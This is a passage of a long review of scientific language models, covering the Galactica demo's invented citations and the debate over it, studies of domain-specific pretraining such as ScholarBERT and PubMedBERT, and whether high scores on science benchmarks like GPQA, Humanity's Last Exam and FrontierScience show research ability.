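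Taylor said that the team raised the temperature because it improved the rest of the text, and he regards the invented citations as mostly a problem of implementation. The higher temperature surely made the demo somewhat less accurate, but results in the appendix suggest that it was only part of the problem. In the team's own test, a version of the model invented papers for more than half of the least-cited methods.

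The team could have caught many of these inventions before users saw them. To fill in the appendix table, they must have had some way to tell whether a paper the model named was real, and the same check could have removed or flagged invented titles on the website.

### The critics' arguments

Black mainly worried that the text would end up in real submissions, where he expected reviewers to struggle to detect it. Researchers would then be cited for papers they had never written, and later papers would copy those citations. He argued that a warning on the website could not prevent this because it would not appear in the papers that used the text.

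Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole approach. She wrote that a language model has no access to truth, only to information about how words are distributed in its training data. The citation results both support and complicate her argument. When a paper appears often enough in the corpus, this information is enough for the model to name it correctly about four times in five. The model is less reliable on rare papers, and readers can't tell which citations are wrong because an invented one looks like a real one.

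Researchers writing in The Conversation tried Galactica on their own fields and found that it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They argued that an explanation only an expert can check is no use to the people who need it. This is a strong objection to having Galactica write encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, but a weaker one when an expert wants a first draft. The researchers accept that use, which they describe as a fancy autocomplete.

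Marcus predicted an enormous increase in misinformation. The Decoder's reporter was more doubtful, because comparable open models were already available and had not by then produced the flood of fake news people had feared. Ng supported the research and found the model's results impressive, but he wanted Meta to weigh the likely benefits and harms before opening the demo, perhaps by trying it with a limited group. He also thought people would have given more leeway to a company they distrusted less.

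### The defence

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, compared Galactica to a car's driving assistant, which helps a driver who remains in charge. In the comments on Gelman's *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022), he called it "a super predictive keyboard" and stressed that it was a research project, not a product. He likened prompts about crushed glass to stabbing someone with a kitchen knife, and said most of the critics had never tried the model.

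LeCun's comparisons describe a sensible use for Galactica, but Meta had promised more. On launch day, LeCun tweeted that people could type a text and Galactica would generate a paper with references and formulas. Gelman also found LeCun's complaint about misuse inconsistent. LeCun had said the demo existed so that people could find weaknesses and give feedback, and strange prompts are one way to find them.

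Taylor conceded more in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. He wrote that his team of eight, far smaller than its competitors, had been "overstretched and lost situational awareness", and had released a base model without checks. One purpose of the demo was to learn what scientists would ask, which would have helped the team train the model further. Instead, he said, journalists asked it questions outside its domain, and the team should have known better.

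The point about Galactica's domain is fair for bears in space and crushed glass, which no scientist would seriously ask about. It doesn't apply to the questions about vaccines, Black's questions about his own research, or the muddled algorithms, a subject covered by the machine learning papers in the corpus. It applies least to the invented references, because the team had created special markers for citations and planned to offer them to people writing papers.

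The team had also disclosed the risk. The website carried four warnings, including one that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output from language models". The team's notes on the model say that it often makes things up, especially about less-cited scientific concepts, which matches the pattern in the appendix. Critics who showed that Galactica invented papers were therefore confirming a known problem. But the warnings were general, and users could not tell from them that the rate of invention might be close to zero for one reference and above half for another.

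People's expectations, as well as Galactica's errors, contributed to the demo's failure. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that people had expected a product they could use to write their papers, and that the gap between that expectation and the research was too big. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta closed the demo. ChatGPT also invented things, as OpenAI admitted, but it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Taylor attributes much of its success to its chat interface. OpenAI also did not present ChatGPT as a source of scientific knowledge, so false answers did less damage to the company's claims.

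Accounts differ on who closed the demo. LeCun wrote that the team decided to close it because the reaction had left them distraught, and Pineau said that Meta wanted to avoid misleading people. Taylor told Lambert that there were other reasons, which he was not sure he could discuss.

### What the evaluation left out

The benchmarks did not measure the accuracy of free-form text, which the website offered. Most of Galactica's tests require an option, a number, a name or a formula. The paper includes samples of an encyclopedia article, a survey and lecture notes, but Taylor and colleagues did not count how many of the statements in such texts are true. They could have done this by splitting a set of articles into separate claims and having experts check each one. They did recognise the problem, writing under future work that people need assurances that a model's output is correct and factual,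 and that this is critical for real applications.

Galactica's evaluation focused less on whether the model could decline to answer. The closest evidence is one line in a long appendix table of general language tasks. It reports results on Known Unknowns, which includes questions that nobody can answer and has the model choose between a definite answer and "unknown". Galactica scored 41.3%, OPT 52.2% and BLOOM 50.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The task is small, and Galactica's score matches 19 correct answers out of 46, so it is compatible with guessing. But it gives no sign that Galactica could recognise what it didn't know, and the paper does not list this among its limitations.

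Accuracy scores give a model no reason to decline, because a blank counts the same as a mistake. Suppose instead that a correct citation earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. The expected score for each citation is then

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

where p is the chance that the citation is correct. Answering is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. By this rule, the model that wrote titles should have left out citations for methods that the corpus cites fewer than about 25 times, and for datasets that it cites fewer than about 50 times. For methods cited once, answering would have cost 72 points per hundred questions. If a false reference does more damage than a correct one does good, as it may in a published paper, the model should decline more often still.

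The team also did not test for the danger that Black described, harm from confident errors. Their harm tests covered stereotypes and toxic language. Measuring the danger from confident errors would require human participants. Researchers could, for example, give scientists Galactica's summaries and count how many false statements they accept, inside and outside their own fields. Meta was aware of the danger, because the website warned that Galactica's text might look authentic and confident but still be wrong, but the paper does not list it as a limitation.

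That list includes the bias towards popular papers and advice against relying on Galactica for general knowledge, but not invented citations. Taylor and colleagues wrote that, because of the bias, the model probably needed additions before anyone used it in a finished product. In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) see a wider danger that models which organise scientific information could steer research and leave less room for chance discoveries.

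### Looking papers up instead of remembering them

As a next step, Taylor and colleagues recommended *retrieval*, in which a model searches a collection of documents before it answers. Marcus similarly complained that Galactica could not check its claims online. Retrieval addresses the weakness shown in the appendix, because a database stores a paper cited once as reliably as one cited a thousand times.

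Lambert told Taylor that he had been asking models newer than Galactica to explain DPO, a recent method for fine-tuning language models, for six months to a year. Those without internet access all got it wrong and made up nonsense. Taylor replied that training text is scarcest for the newest knowledge.

If a system copies its references from a database, they will be real, but they may still be the wrong ones. The version of Galactica that wrote codes had a similar problem with methods cited once: it seldom invented a paper, but 94.7% of its answers were wrong. A test of a system that searches the literature therefore has to check both that each paper exists and that it supports the sentence that cites it.

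## Does training on scientific text make a model better at science?

A model that can look papers up has less need to learn them in training, so it is worth knowing how much the training on scientific text helped in the first place. Comparing two finished models rarely settles this, because they usually differ in several ways at once:

- the text they learned from
- their size
- the amount of training, in steps and in passes through the text
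- how carefully researchers tuned each one for the test
- how familiar each one was with the format of the questions

The largest Galactica and BLOOM models differ in all five respects. When Galactica scores higher, the reason could be the scientific papers it trained on, its four passes through the corpus, its 1.3 million training prompts or the care its own team took in running the test.

In a clean experiment, researchers would train two networks of the same size for the same number of steps, one on scientific papers and one on general text. They would build both vocabularies by the same method, keep practice questions out of both training sets, and spend equal effort tuning each network. They would repeat everything several times to measure the effect of chance.

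### ScholarBERT

Hong, Ajith and colleagues (2022), in *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science*, came close to this for encoders. They trained seven new models, called ScholarBERT, and compared them with seven existing ones. The new models had 340 or 770 million parameters. Their training text came from 75 million articles, of which 45% were in biomedicine, 23% in technology and 20% in the physical sciences.

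Some versions trained on all 221 billion tokens of this collection and others on a random 10% or 1%. Two versions also trained on Wikipedia and books, which brought the largest corpus to 224 billion tokens. Every version trained for 33,000 steps, which took about 8,000 GPU hours. This was roughly one pass through the full collection, so the models with the 1% sample must have repeated it about a hundred times. These comparisons therefore keep the amount of computation fixed and change only how much distinct text a model sees.

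The team fine-tuned each model five times on each of 12 tests. Eight ask for names in a text, two for the relation between two names, and two for the topic of a title or abstract. Seven of the 12 come from SciBERT's own evaluation. The new ones include terms from school science exams and from papers on materials and sociology. The table gives average F1 scores for eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Names (8 tests) | Relations (2) | Topics (2) | All 12 |
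|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 3.3 billion | 74.7 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 3.3 billion | 76.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| SciBERT | 110 million | 3.2 billion | 76.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 79.0 |
| PubMedBERT | 110 million | 16.8 billion | 76.1 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| ScholarBERT, 1% | 340 million | 2.2 billion | 76.1 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| ScholarBERT, all | 340 million | 221 billion | 76.5 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
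| ScholarBERT-XL, 1% | 770 million | 2.2 billion | 76.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| ScholarBERT-XL, all | 770 million | 221 billion | 75.7 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |

The largest ScholarBERT had seven times as many parameters as SciBERT and about 70 times as much training text, yet its average score was 0.3 points lower. BERT-Large, trained only on books and Wikipedia, narrowly had the highest average of the 14 models. SciBERT beat BERT-Base, a general model of the same size, by 1.8 points. BERT-Large beat BERT-Base by 2.0 points, so tripling the size of the network helped about as much as switching to scientific text.

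Training ScholarBERT on a hundred times more distinct text raised its average score by only 0.7 points, in both model sizes. The gain came mostly from the tests on relations, where a bigger network also helped, while scores for finding names hardly changed. Hong and colleagues write that the extra text changed the 770-million-parameter model's score by no more than one point on ten of the 12 tests. In their tables this is true of only six, and on four of the other six the model trained on more text did worse.

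Matching the training text to the test helped reliably only in biomedicine. PubMedBERT, which was trained only on biomedical text, came first on all five biomedical tests. On the school exam questions it scored 69.7, nearly nine points below BERT-Base, probably because its training text contained so little everyday English. On the sociology papers, a model trained on papers about batteries did best, which suggests that differences of a few points on some of these tests have little to do with a model's knowledge.

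Training helped a lot at first, but later training added little. Hong and colleagues saved a copy of each model after about 900 steps and fine-tuned it for 75 passes through the labelled examples. On average, these copies scored 19.9 points lower than the finished models, which had trained for 33,000 steps, did after only five passes. Fine-tuning the finished models for 75 passes instead of five added only 0.39 points.

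The program that built the vocabulary for the full collection overflowed when it counted very common fragments, and left out words such as "the", "is" and "for". The team fixed the fault and trained again, but the models with the correct vocabulary performed about as well as those with the faulty one, which is another sign that the tests are undemanding.

The study has two limits. ScholarBERT's training procedure differs from BERT's, so only comparisons within each model family hold the procedure constant. All 12 tests are labelling tasks, and Hong and colleagues list question answering as future work, so their results don't rule out that more scientific text would help a model draw conclusions.

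### Starting from scratch on biomedical text

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft, who built PubMedBERT, asked whether a biomedical model benefits from learning general English first, as BioBERT had. PubMedBERT is the same size as BioBERT, but they trained it from scratch on 14 million PubMed abstracts (3.2 billion words). They then fine-tuned all the models with the same procedure on the 13 datasets of their BLURB benchmark.

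Six of the 13 also appear in SciBERT's evaluation, some in different versions. BLURB leaves out SciBERT's tests on computer science, citations and grammar, and adds others, such as one on interactions between drugs. These are the averages for each type of task:

| Task type | Datasets | BERT | SciBERT | BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| Parts of a clinical trial | 1 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
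| Relations | 3 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| Document topics | 1 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Questions | 2 | 61.0 | 68.1 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| **BLURB score** | **13** | **76.1** | **78.9** | **80.3** | **81.2** |

The BLURB score gives each type of task equal weight so that the many name-finding datasets don't dominate. A sentence-similarity test with only 20 pairs therefore counts as much as all five name-finding datasets together. That test accounts for 44% of PubMedBERT's overall lead over SciBERT, and the two question-answering datasets account for another 26%. PubMedBERT leads SciBERT by 0.6 points on name-finding.

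Gu and colleagues trained one model on general text and then on PubMed, and another on PubMed alone, with the same vocabulary and the same total computation. The first scored 80.0 on BLURB and the second 81.2. A model trained on PubMed alone for half as long scored 80.2, so the time spent on general text did not improve the score. The evidence that it lowered the score is weaker, because 0.7 points of the gap between the two fully trained models come from a single set of 140 questions, on which they differ by 12 answers.

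More biomedical text made little difference, as in the ScholarBERT study. When Gu and colleagues added full papers to the abstracts, the training text grew to about five times as many words, but the score fell slightly to 81.0. It reached 81.5 only after 60% more training. The kind of text mattered more than the quantity. RoBERTa, which was trained on 160 gigabytes of web pages, scored 76.5, barely above BERT.

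### The effect of fine-tuning

Some members of the same team later measured how much results depend on fine-tuning, the last step. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021) varied how they fine-tuned models trained on PubMed.

BERT-style models normally attach a code to each token to mark which of two texts it belongs to, such as PubMedQA's question or its abstract. When the team gave both texts the same code during fine-tuning, a model's score on PubMedQA rose from 55.8% to 63.9% with no change to its pretraining. That gain is nearly twice PubMedBERT's 4.2-point lead over ordinary BERT on this test.

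Other fine-tuning choices had similar effects. Freezing a model's lower layers during fine-tuning raised its average on the two question sets from 71.7 to 76.3, while resetting its top layer lowered it to 69.3. Tinn and colleagues also found that larger models are harder to fine-tune on small datasets, so a comparison that ignores this can make a larger model look worse than it is. PubMedQA has only 450 training questions, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a lucky fine-tuning setting for the benefit of training on scientific text.

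### Outside tests of Galactica

Galactica can be tested without fine-tuning, which removes one source of confusion and leaves the others. The first broad test by outsiders came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Sun, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SciEval*, put together about 18,000 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, mostly from a website where students ask for help. GPT-4 turned them into multiple-choice questions by writing three wrong answers for each. These are the average scores on the main set:

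| Model | Kind of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general, tuned for chat | 73.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | general, tuned for chat | 67.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion parameters | scientific | 55.0% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | LLaMA tuned on instructions | 53.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | scientific | 50.9% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | LLaMA tuned on instructions | 46.5% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | general, not tuned | 37.0% |
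| LLaMA, 7 billion | general, not tuned | 28.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on a large scientific corpus helps, because Galactica did far better than other models of similar size. The smaller Galactica does lead the similarly sized version of LLaMA, Meta's general model, by 22.5 points. But it leads Alpaca, which is that same LLaMA after further training on instructions and answers, by only 4.3 points. Most of the gap therefore disappears when the general model has also been trained to answer questions.

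Leakage may explain part of the remainder. PubMedQA's 1,000 expert-labelled questions make up about a fifth of SciEval's biology section, and Galactica's training data probably included about half of them.

Sun and colleagues also report that Galactica beat GPT-4 on calculations about molecules, such as molecular weights. Its average squared error was 486, against 891 for GPT-4. Vicuna, which had no scientific training, also beat GPT-4, with an error of 767. A few answers that are far off can dominate this measure. Across all the chemistry questions, GPT-4 got 11.1% exactly right and the larger Galactica model got 0.9%.

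*What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, the comparison that GPT-4 won, gave the 30-billion-parameter Galactica an average rank of 4.5 among five models over eight tasks, the same as a chat version of Llama 2 less than half its size. Galactica ranked above that model on predicting properties, yields and reactions, and on identifying the ingredients needed to make a given product. It came last at naming molecules, the task that had provided the Galactica paper's best evidence that the model had learned general rules. The prompts may have put Galactica at a disadvantage because they told the model to act as an expert chemist, in the style of instructions for a chat model.

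In 2024 the Shanghai group tested Galactica again, as a rival to a science model of their own. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SciDFM*, gave every model the questions without examples. The table shows five of the benchmarks and the average the group reports over all of them:

| Model | SciEval | GSM8K | MATH | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 27.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 29.8 | 66.8 | 33.0 |
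| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 46.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 48.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 33.9 | 22.8 | 3.9 | 34.3 | 77.8 | 45.5 |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 54.2 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 48.4 | 58.8 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59.7 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 52.7 | 26.6 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, tuned on instructions | 64.9 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 72.0 | 67.4 |

In 2024, Galactica beat Llama 2 models of similar size on most of these tests, but it scored below Llama 3, a general model about a quarter the size of the larger Galactica. The group's own science model, SciDFM, averaged 61.6, also below the tuned Llama 3, although more than half of SciDFM's training text was scientific.

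PubMedQA scores depend heavily on whether a model answers in the expected form, which is a reason for caution about all such tables. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters got 389 of the 500 questions right, one more than the largest Galactica model got in the Galactica paper. Llama 3 scored 26.6%, worse than picking one of the three answers at random, and 72.0% after instruction tuning. Its grasp of medical evidence cannot have changed that much.

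Galactica beat GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, at predicting the properties of molecules. On five MoleculeNet benchmarks, where guessing scores 50, the 30-billion-parameter version of Galactica averaged 71.8 and GPT-4o averaged 59.3. Galactica had trained on hundreds of thousands of prompts about chemical properties and GPT-4o received no examples, so Galactica's lead could come from practice on these particular tasks.

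All these results are for models from 2022 to 2024. General models have since improved so much that small, cheap ones can do specialist classification from written instructions, as an astronomy contest showed.

### Small tuned encoders against general models

Observatories keep lists of the papers that use their telescopes, and librarians compile most of these lists by hand. In a 2025 contest called TRACS, programs had to do this for 9,194 combinations of a paper and a telescope. For each one, they had to name the telescope (Hubble, Chandra, James Webb or none) and choose one of four labels: the paper uses the telescope's data for new results, describes an instrument, mentions the telescope in passing, or refers to something else with a similar name. The score was the average of two macro F1 scores, one for the telescope and one for the labels.

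| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SciBERT without fine-tuning | 0.18 |
| Random answers | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b, the general model used as a baseline | 0.31 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned in Bonn | 0.73 |
| Word counts and a simple classifier | 0.82 |
| gpt-5-mini with a text search | 0.84 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned by the winner | 0.89 |

In *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction*, the Bonn team took its fine-tuned encoder's lead over gpt-oss-20b as evidence that matching a model to its field matters more than size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight general model with 20 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as SciBERT. But it scored only slightly above random answers, so it is a poor stand-in for general models.

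Wu, Peek and colleagues (2025), in *amc*, scored 0.84 with gpt-5-mini, a small commercial model, without training anything. Their program searches each paper for the names of the telescope and its instruments, and keeps three sentences on either side of each match. A smaller model ranks these passages, and gpt-5-mini reads the best 15 along with definitions of the four labels. The test cost about $10. They inspected 100 random training examples and found five with doubtful labels or missing text, so even a perfect reader would not have scored 1.

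Two teams that used SciBERT in the WASP-2025 shared task on classifying telescope bibliographies scored 0.73 and 0.89. SciBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so each team had to choose which part of a paper to use. The Bonn team, which scored 0.73, joined the sections in order, with the long body before the acknowledgements, and used either the first 512 tokens or ten random chunks. *Efficient Context-Limited Telescope Bibliography Classification for the WASP-2025 Shared Task Using SciBERT* (Naidu, 2026) describes the winning entry, which scored 0.89. Naidu left out the body to make room for the acknowledgements, where astronomers often thank the observatory.

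Naidu also put the telescope's name into the input. The test data had no column for it, but Wu and colleagues point out that each entry's identification code ends with the name of a candidate telescope. Identifying the telescope counted for half the score, so having the name in the input probably explains much of the difference. The Bonn model had to identify the telescope from the text, and it confused Hubble with James Webb.

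Even a word-counting program, given the telescope's name, beat the Bonn team's SciBERT by nine points. Naidu credits the winning result to SciBERT's pretraining on scientific papers, but neither SciBERT team tested this by fine-tuning an ordinary BERT in the same way. The untuned SciBERT's results don't show whether pretraining helped either, because its final layer had random weights and its answers were close to noise.

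### Which tasks gain

Training on scientific text makes a small network better at finding names and relations, usually by one to five points and most reliably in biomedicine. A larger network trained on general text can make up much of that difference. Fine-tuned encoders are still a sensible choice when thousands of labelled examples exist, because they take little compute to run. Without such examples, a general model with good instructions is now likely to do better.

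Training on scientific text barely helps a model sort papers by field. All 14 models in the ScholarBERT study scored between 71.5 and 73.9 on the Paper Field dataset, and SciBERT beat BERT-Base by 0.36 points, almost exactly the 0.34 that SciBERT's developers had reported. Training on citations matters far more than the starting model for finding related papers, since SciNCL did nearly as well when it started from BERT-Large as from SciBERT.

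The case for specialised training is strongest for molecules and proteins, because ordinary text contains few of the strings that represent them. On questions about protein function, SciDFM scored 0.60 in ROUGE-L and GPT-4o scored 0.06. However, those questions come from Mol-Instructions, where copying the answer for the most similar training protein works well, and SciDFM had trained on that collection. The useful training data here also comes mostly from sequence databases, and less from papers.

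Outside tests using exam questions do not show how much Galactica learned from papers and how much from practice questions, and newer general models now outscore it. We know least about whether training on scientific text helps models draw conclusions from evidence they are given. Almost all the results come from PubMedQA, where changing how the input is marked can change a model's score by eight points.

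## Does a high score on science questions show that a model can do research?

General models now answer most graduate-level science questions correctly. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, compared with 70% for experts. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Scores rose even faster on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder and broader test. The best score on the full exam was 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with access to tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

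It is tempting to conclude that such a model can do research, much as Taylor and colleagues took Galactica's MMLU and MATH scores as evidence of reasoning. The conclusion depends on three premises:

- Answering the questions takes reasoning.
- The model did not meet the questions or their answers in training.
- The ability behind the score carries over to research.

It also assumes that the official answers are right, which is not always true of these exams.

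### How the exams were built

To write GPQA, David Rein and colleagues paid specialists nearly $100 an hour on average. Another expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a further expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried each question with full access to the web, typically spending more than half an hour on it. They got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

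Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the top three models in September 2026 all scored about 95%, less than a percentage point apart. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

HLE has 2,500 public questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how nearly 1,000 experts competed for prizes of up to $5,000 a question. People reviewed a question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed this check, and reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed them to the final set. Answers are short or multiple-choice, so a program can grade them.

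| Model | Tools | HLE score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 2.7% |
| o1 | no | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% |
| Best model in April 2026 | no | 56.8% |
| Best model in April 2026 | yes | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | yes | 74.2% |

The April figures come from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The earliest scores were low by design, because the test's makers had removed the questions that models of the time could answer. So o1's score of 8% did not measure how much of an expert's knowledge it had.

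### Wrong answers in the key

Choosing questions that models get wrong also tends to collect faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the difficulty check. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The test then keeps the 190 unsolved sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

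HLE's human reviewers had little chance of catching all of these errors, since they were told to spend no more than five minutes on each explanation, according to AI World. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the literature, later checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions with its software and human experts. It concluded that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of them (± 3.7 points), according to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

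HLE's makers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%. On their health-related questions, the rate rises to 25% if a single expert's dissent is enough to count a question as faulty. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how much doubt is needed to count an answer as wrong.

These errors can't explain most of the rise in scores. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of HLE, so if 29% of their answers are wrong, the errors affect about 5% of the exam. If the other subjects had no errors, a perfect test-taker would score about 95%. Errors matter more for ranking models that are close together. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second after researchers corrected the questions.

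GPQA's answers are probably more reliable. Experts who checked the original collection agreed with the official answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised as their own. The Diamond subset contains only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear mistake. A model that scores 96% on Diamond may still, on a few questions, be giving the same wrong answer as the question writer.

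### Do the questions need reasoning?

Correct answers to some science questions clearly don't show that a model can do research. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A person could answer it after reading the right anatomy paper, but couldn't work it out from general principles.

Other questions can be answered either by reasoning or from memory. A chemistry question in HLE shows three ring-forming reactions in sequence and asks for the type of each one. A chemist could count the electrons involved and apply the rules for such reactions. But the product, a derivative of endiandric acid, is a well-known textbook case, so a model could also recall the answer.

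From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that GPQA tests narrow expertise, because its designers set out to write questions that clever outsiders could not solve. Outsiders with a search engine scored 34%, which shows that general reasoning and web search are not enough. But the result doesn't show that expertise alone is enough, since a hard physics problem can require both a specialist's formula and several steps of reasoning.

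Better evidence of reasoning comes from testing the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. On new problems in the style of science olympiads, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% at a lower setting and 77.1% at the highest. Its knowledge was the same at both settings, so the 9.6-point gain came from how it used that knowledge. The improvement might include checking arithmetic or recalling a fact after several tries, as well as finding a better line of argument.

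### Had the models seen the answers?

GPQA has been public since 2023 and HLE since early 2025, so newer models may have trained on the questions, or on pages that discuss them. For this reason, HLE's makers list models released after the exam separately, and they keep a private set of questions to detect overfitting. A model that can search the web may also find a published answer unless the testers block the pages that contain it.

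New questions are the best check for leakage. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience from problems that experts wrote for it, and held back most of them to detect leakage later. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad part and Gemini 3 Pro 76%. Few, if any, of the answers could have been in their training data, so strong models can evidently solve difficult science problems they haven't seen. Leakage may have raised their scores on the older exams, but it isn't the main reason they do well.

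### Olympiad problems and research problems

FrontierScience also tests whether this ability extends beyond exams. For its olympiad part, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote problems with a single answer. One problem describes an experiment in which a drug changes how cells splice RNA, and the model must identify what controls the splicing. The answer is the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene. The public set contains 100 of these problems, and a grading model checks whether each answer matches the expert's.

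For the research part, 45 scientists wrote tasks that should take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours. The public set has 60 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5 grades each answer against a list of criteria worth ten points in total, giving points for intermediate steps as well as for the conclusion. An answer needs seven points to count as a success.

GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 both succeeded on 25% of the research tasks. The standard errors are about 6 points for 60 questions and 4 points for 100, so the 52-point gap between the two parts is much too large to be due to chance.

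However, the pass mark widens the gap. A model that earned six of the ten points on every research task would score 0%. The two parts also differ in more than how open-ended their questions are, because low scores on some research tasks can reflect missing knowledge as well as weak research skills. One chemistry task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its properties. One of its ten points requires describing how the new compound reacts with hydroxide and hydrazine, neither of which the question mentions. A good chemist who reasoned well but hadn't read about this compound might well miss that point.

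Wang and colleagues did not test human experts, so we don't know what share of the chemistry tasks a PhD chemist would pass. They also discarded problems that OpenAI's own models solved, which probably lowers those models' scores relative to other models' scores. Every task begins with a clear question, so the scores don't measure how well a model chooses questions, which is much of a scientist's work.

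### Reconstructing published physics

For *PRL-Bench*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) chose 100 theoretical papers published since August 2025 in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. Working with more than ten physicists, they turned each paper into a task that states the goal but not the method. A task has several parts, such as deriving a formula and then checking it by computer. Models could run code but not search the web.

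Each model tried every task five times, and GPT-5 graded both the final answers and the intermediate steps:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 40.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.9 |

These scores include partial credit, so Gemini's 44.3 does not mean that it reproduced 44 papers, and the score is not directly comparable to the 25% on FrontierScience.

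The models' mistakes are more informative than their total scores. For most models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong theory or formula, between a fifth and a third from calculation, and only about a tenth from faulty derivations. Exam questions often contain clues about which formula to use, but in research, choosing the approach is a large part of the problem. By contrast, 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers, often given after it had repeatedly restarted and corrected its derivation.

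PRL-Bench is easier than original research in that every task has an answer somebody has already published. It also leaves out experiments and work that needs large datasets or special software. Physicists usually post papers online before a journal publishes them, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. Even with these advantages, the best model earned less than half the points.

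Research also often combines several fields. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,598 conversations in which a model answers a series of related questions. On questions with definite answers, six large models averaged a 38.7% success rate in conversations about one field, 28.1% with two fields and 27.1% with four. But on the single-field conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 42.5%, while Mixtral-8x7B, a much older and weaker model, scored 74.6%. This ranking suggests that the scores depend heavily on the form of the answers, so the benchmark is weak evidence about how well models combine fields.

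### Predicting scientific results

A researcher needs a sense of which ideas will work. Wu and colleagues tested models for this with CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They took the advances in natural science from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of popular papers and benchmark records. GPT-4o turned the papers' abstracts into four kinds of question, and another model, Grok-3, checked them.

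One paper was about drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. In mice, a certain kind of drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the side effects. The four questions were:

- *Feasibility:* Will researchers show this by December 2025? Answer yes or no.
- *Mechanism:* Which of these four kinds of drug is most likely to achieve it?
- *Solution:* Propose a method that could achieve it.
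- *Timing:* In which month will it happen?

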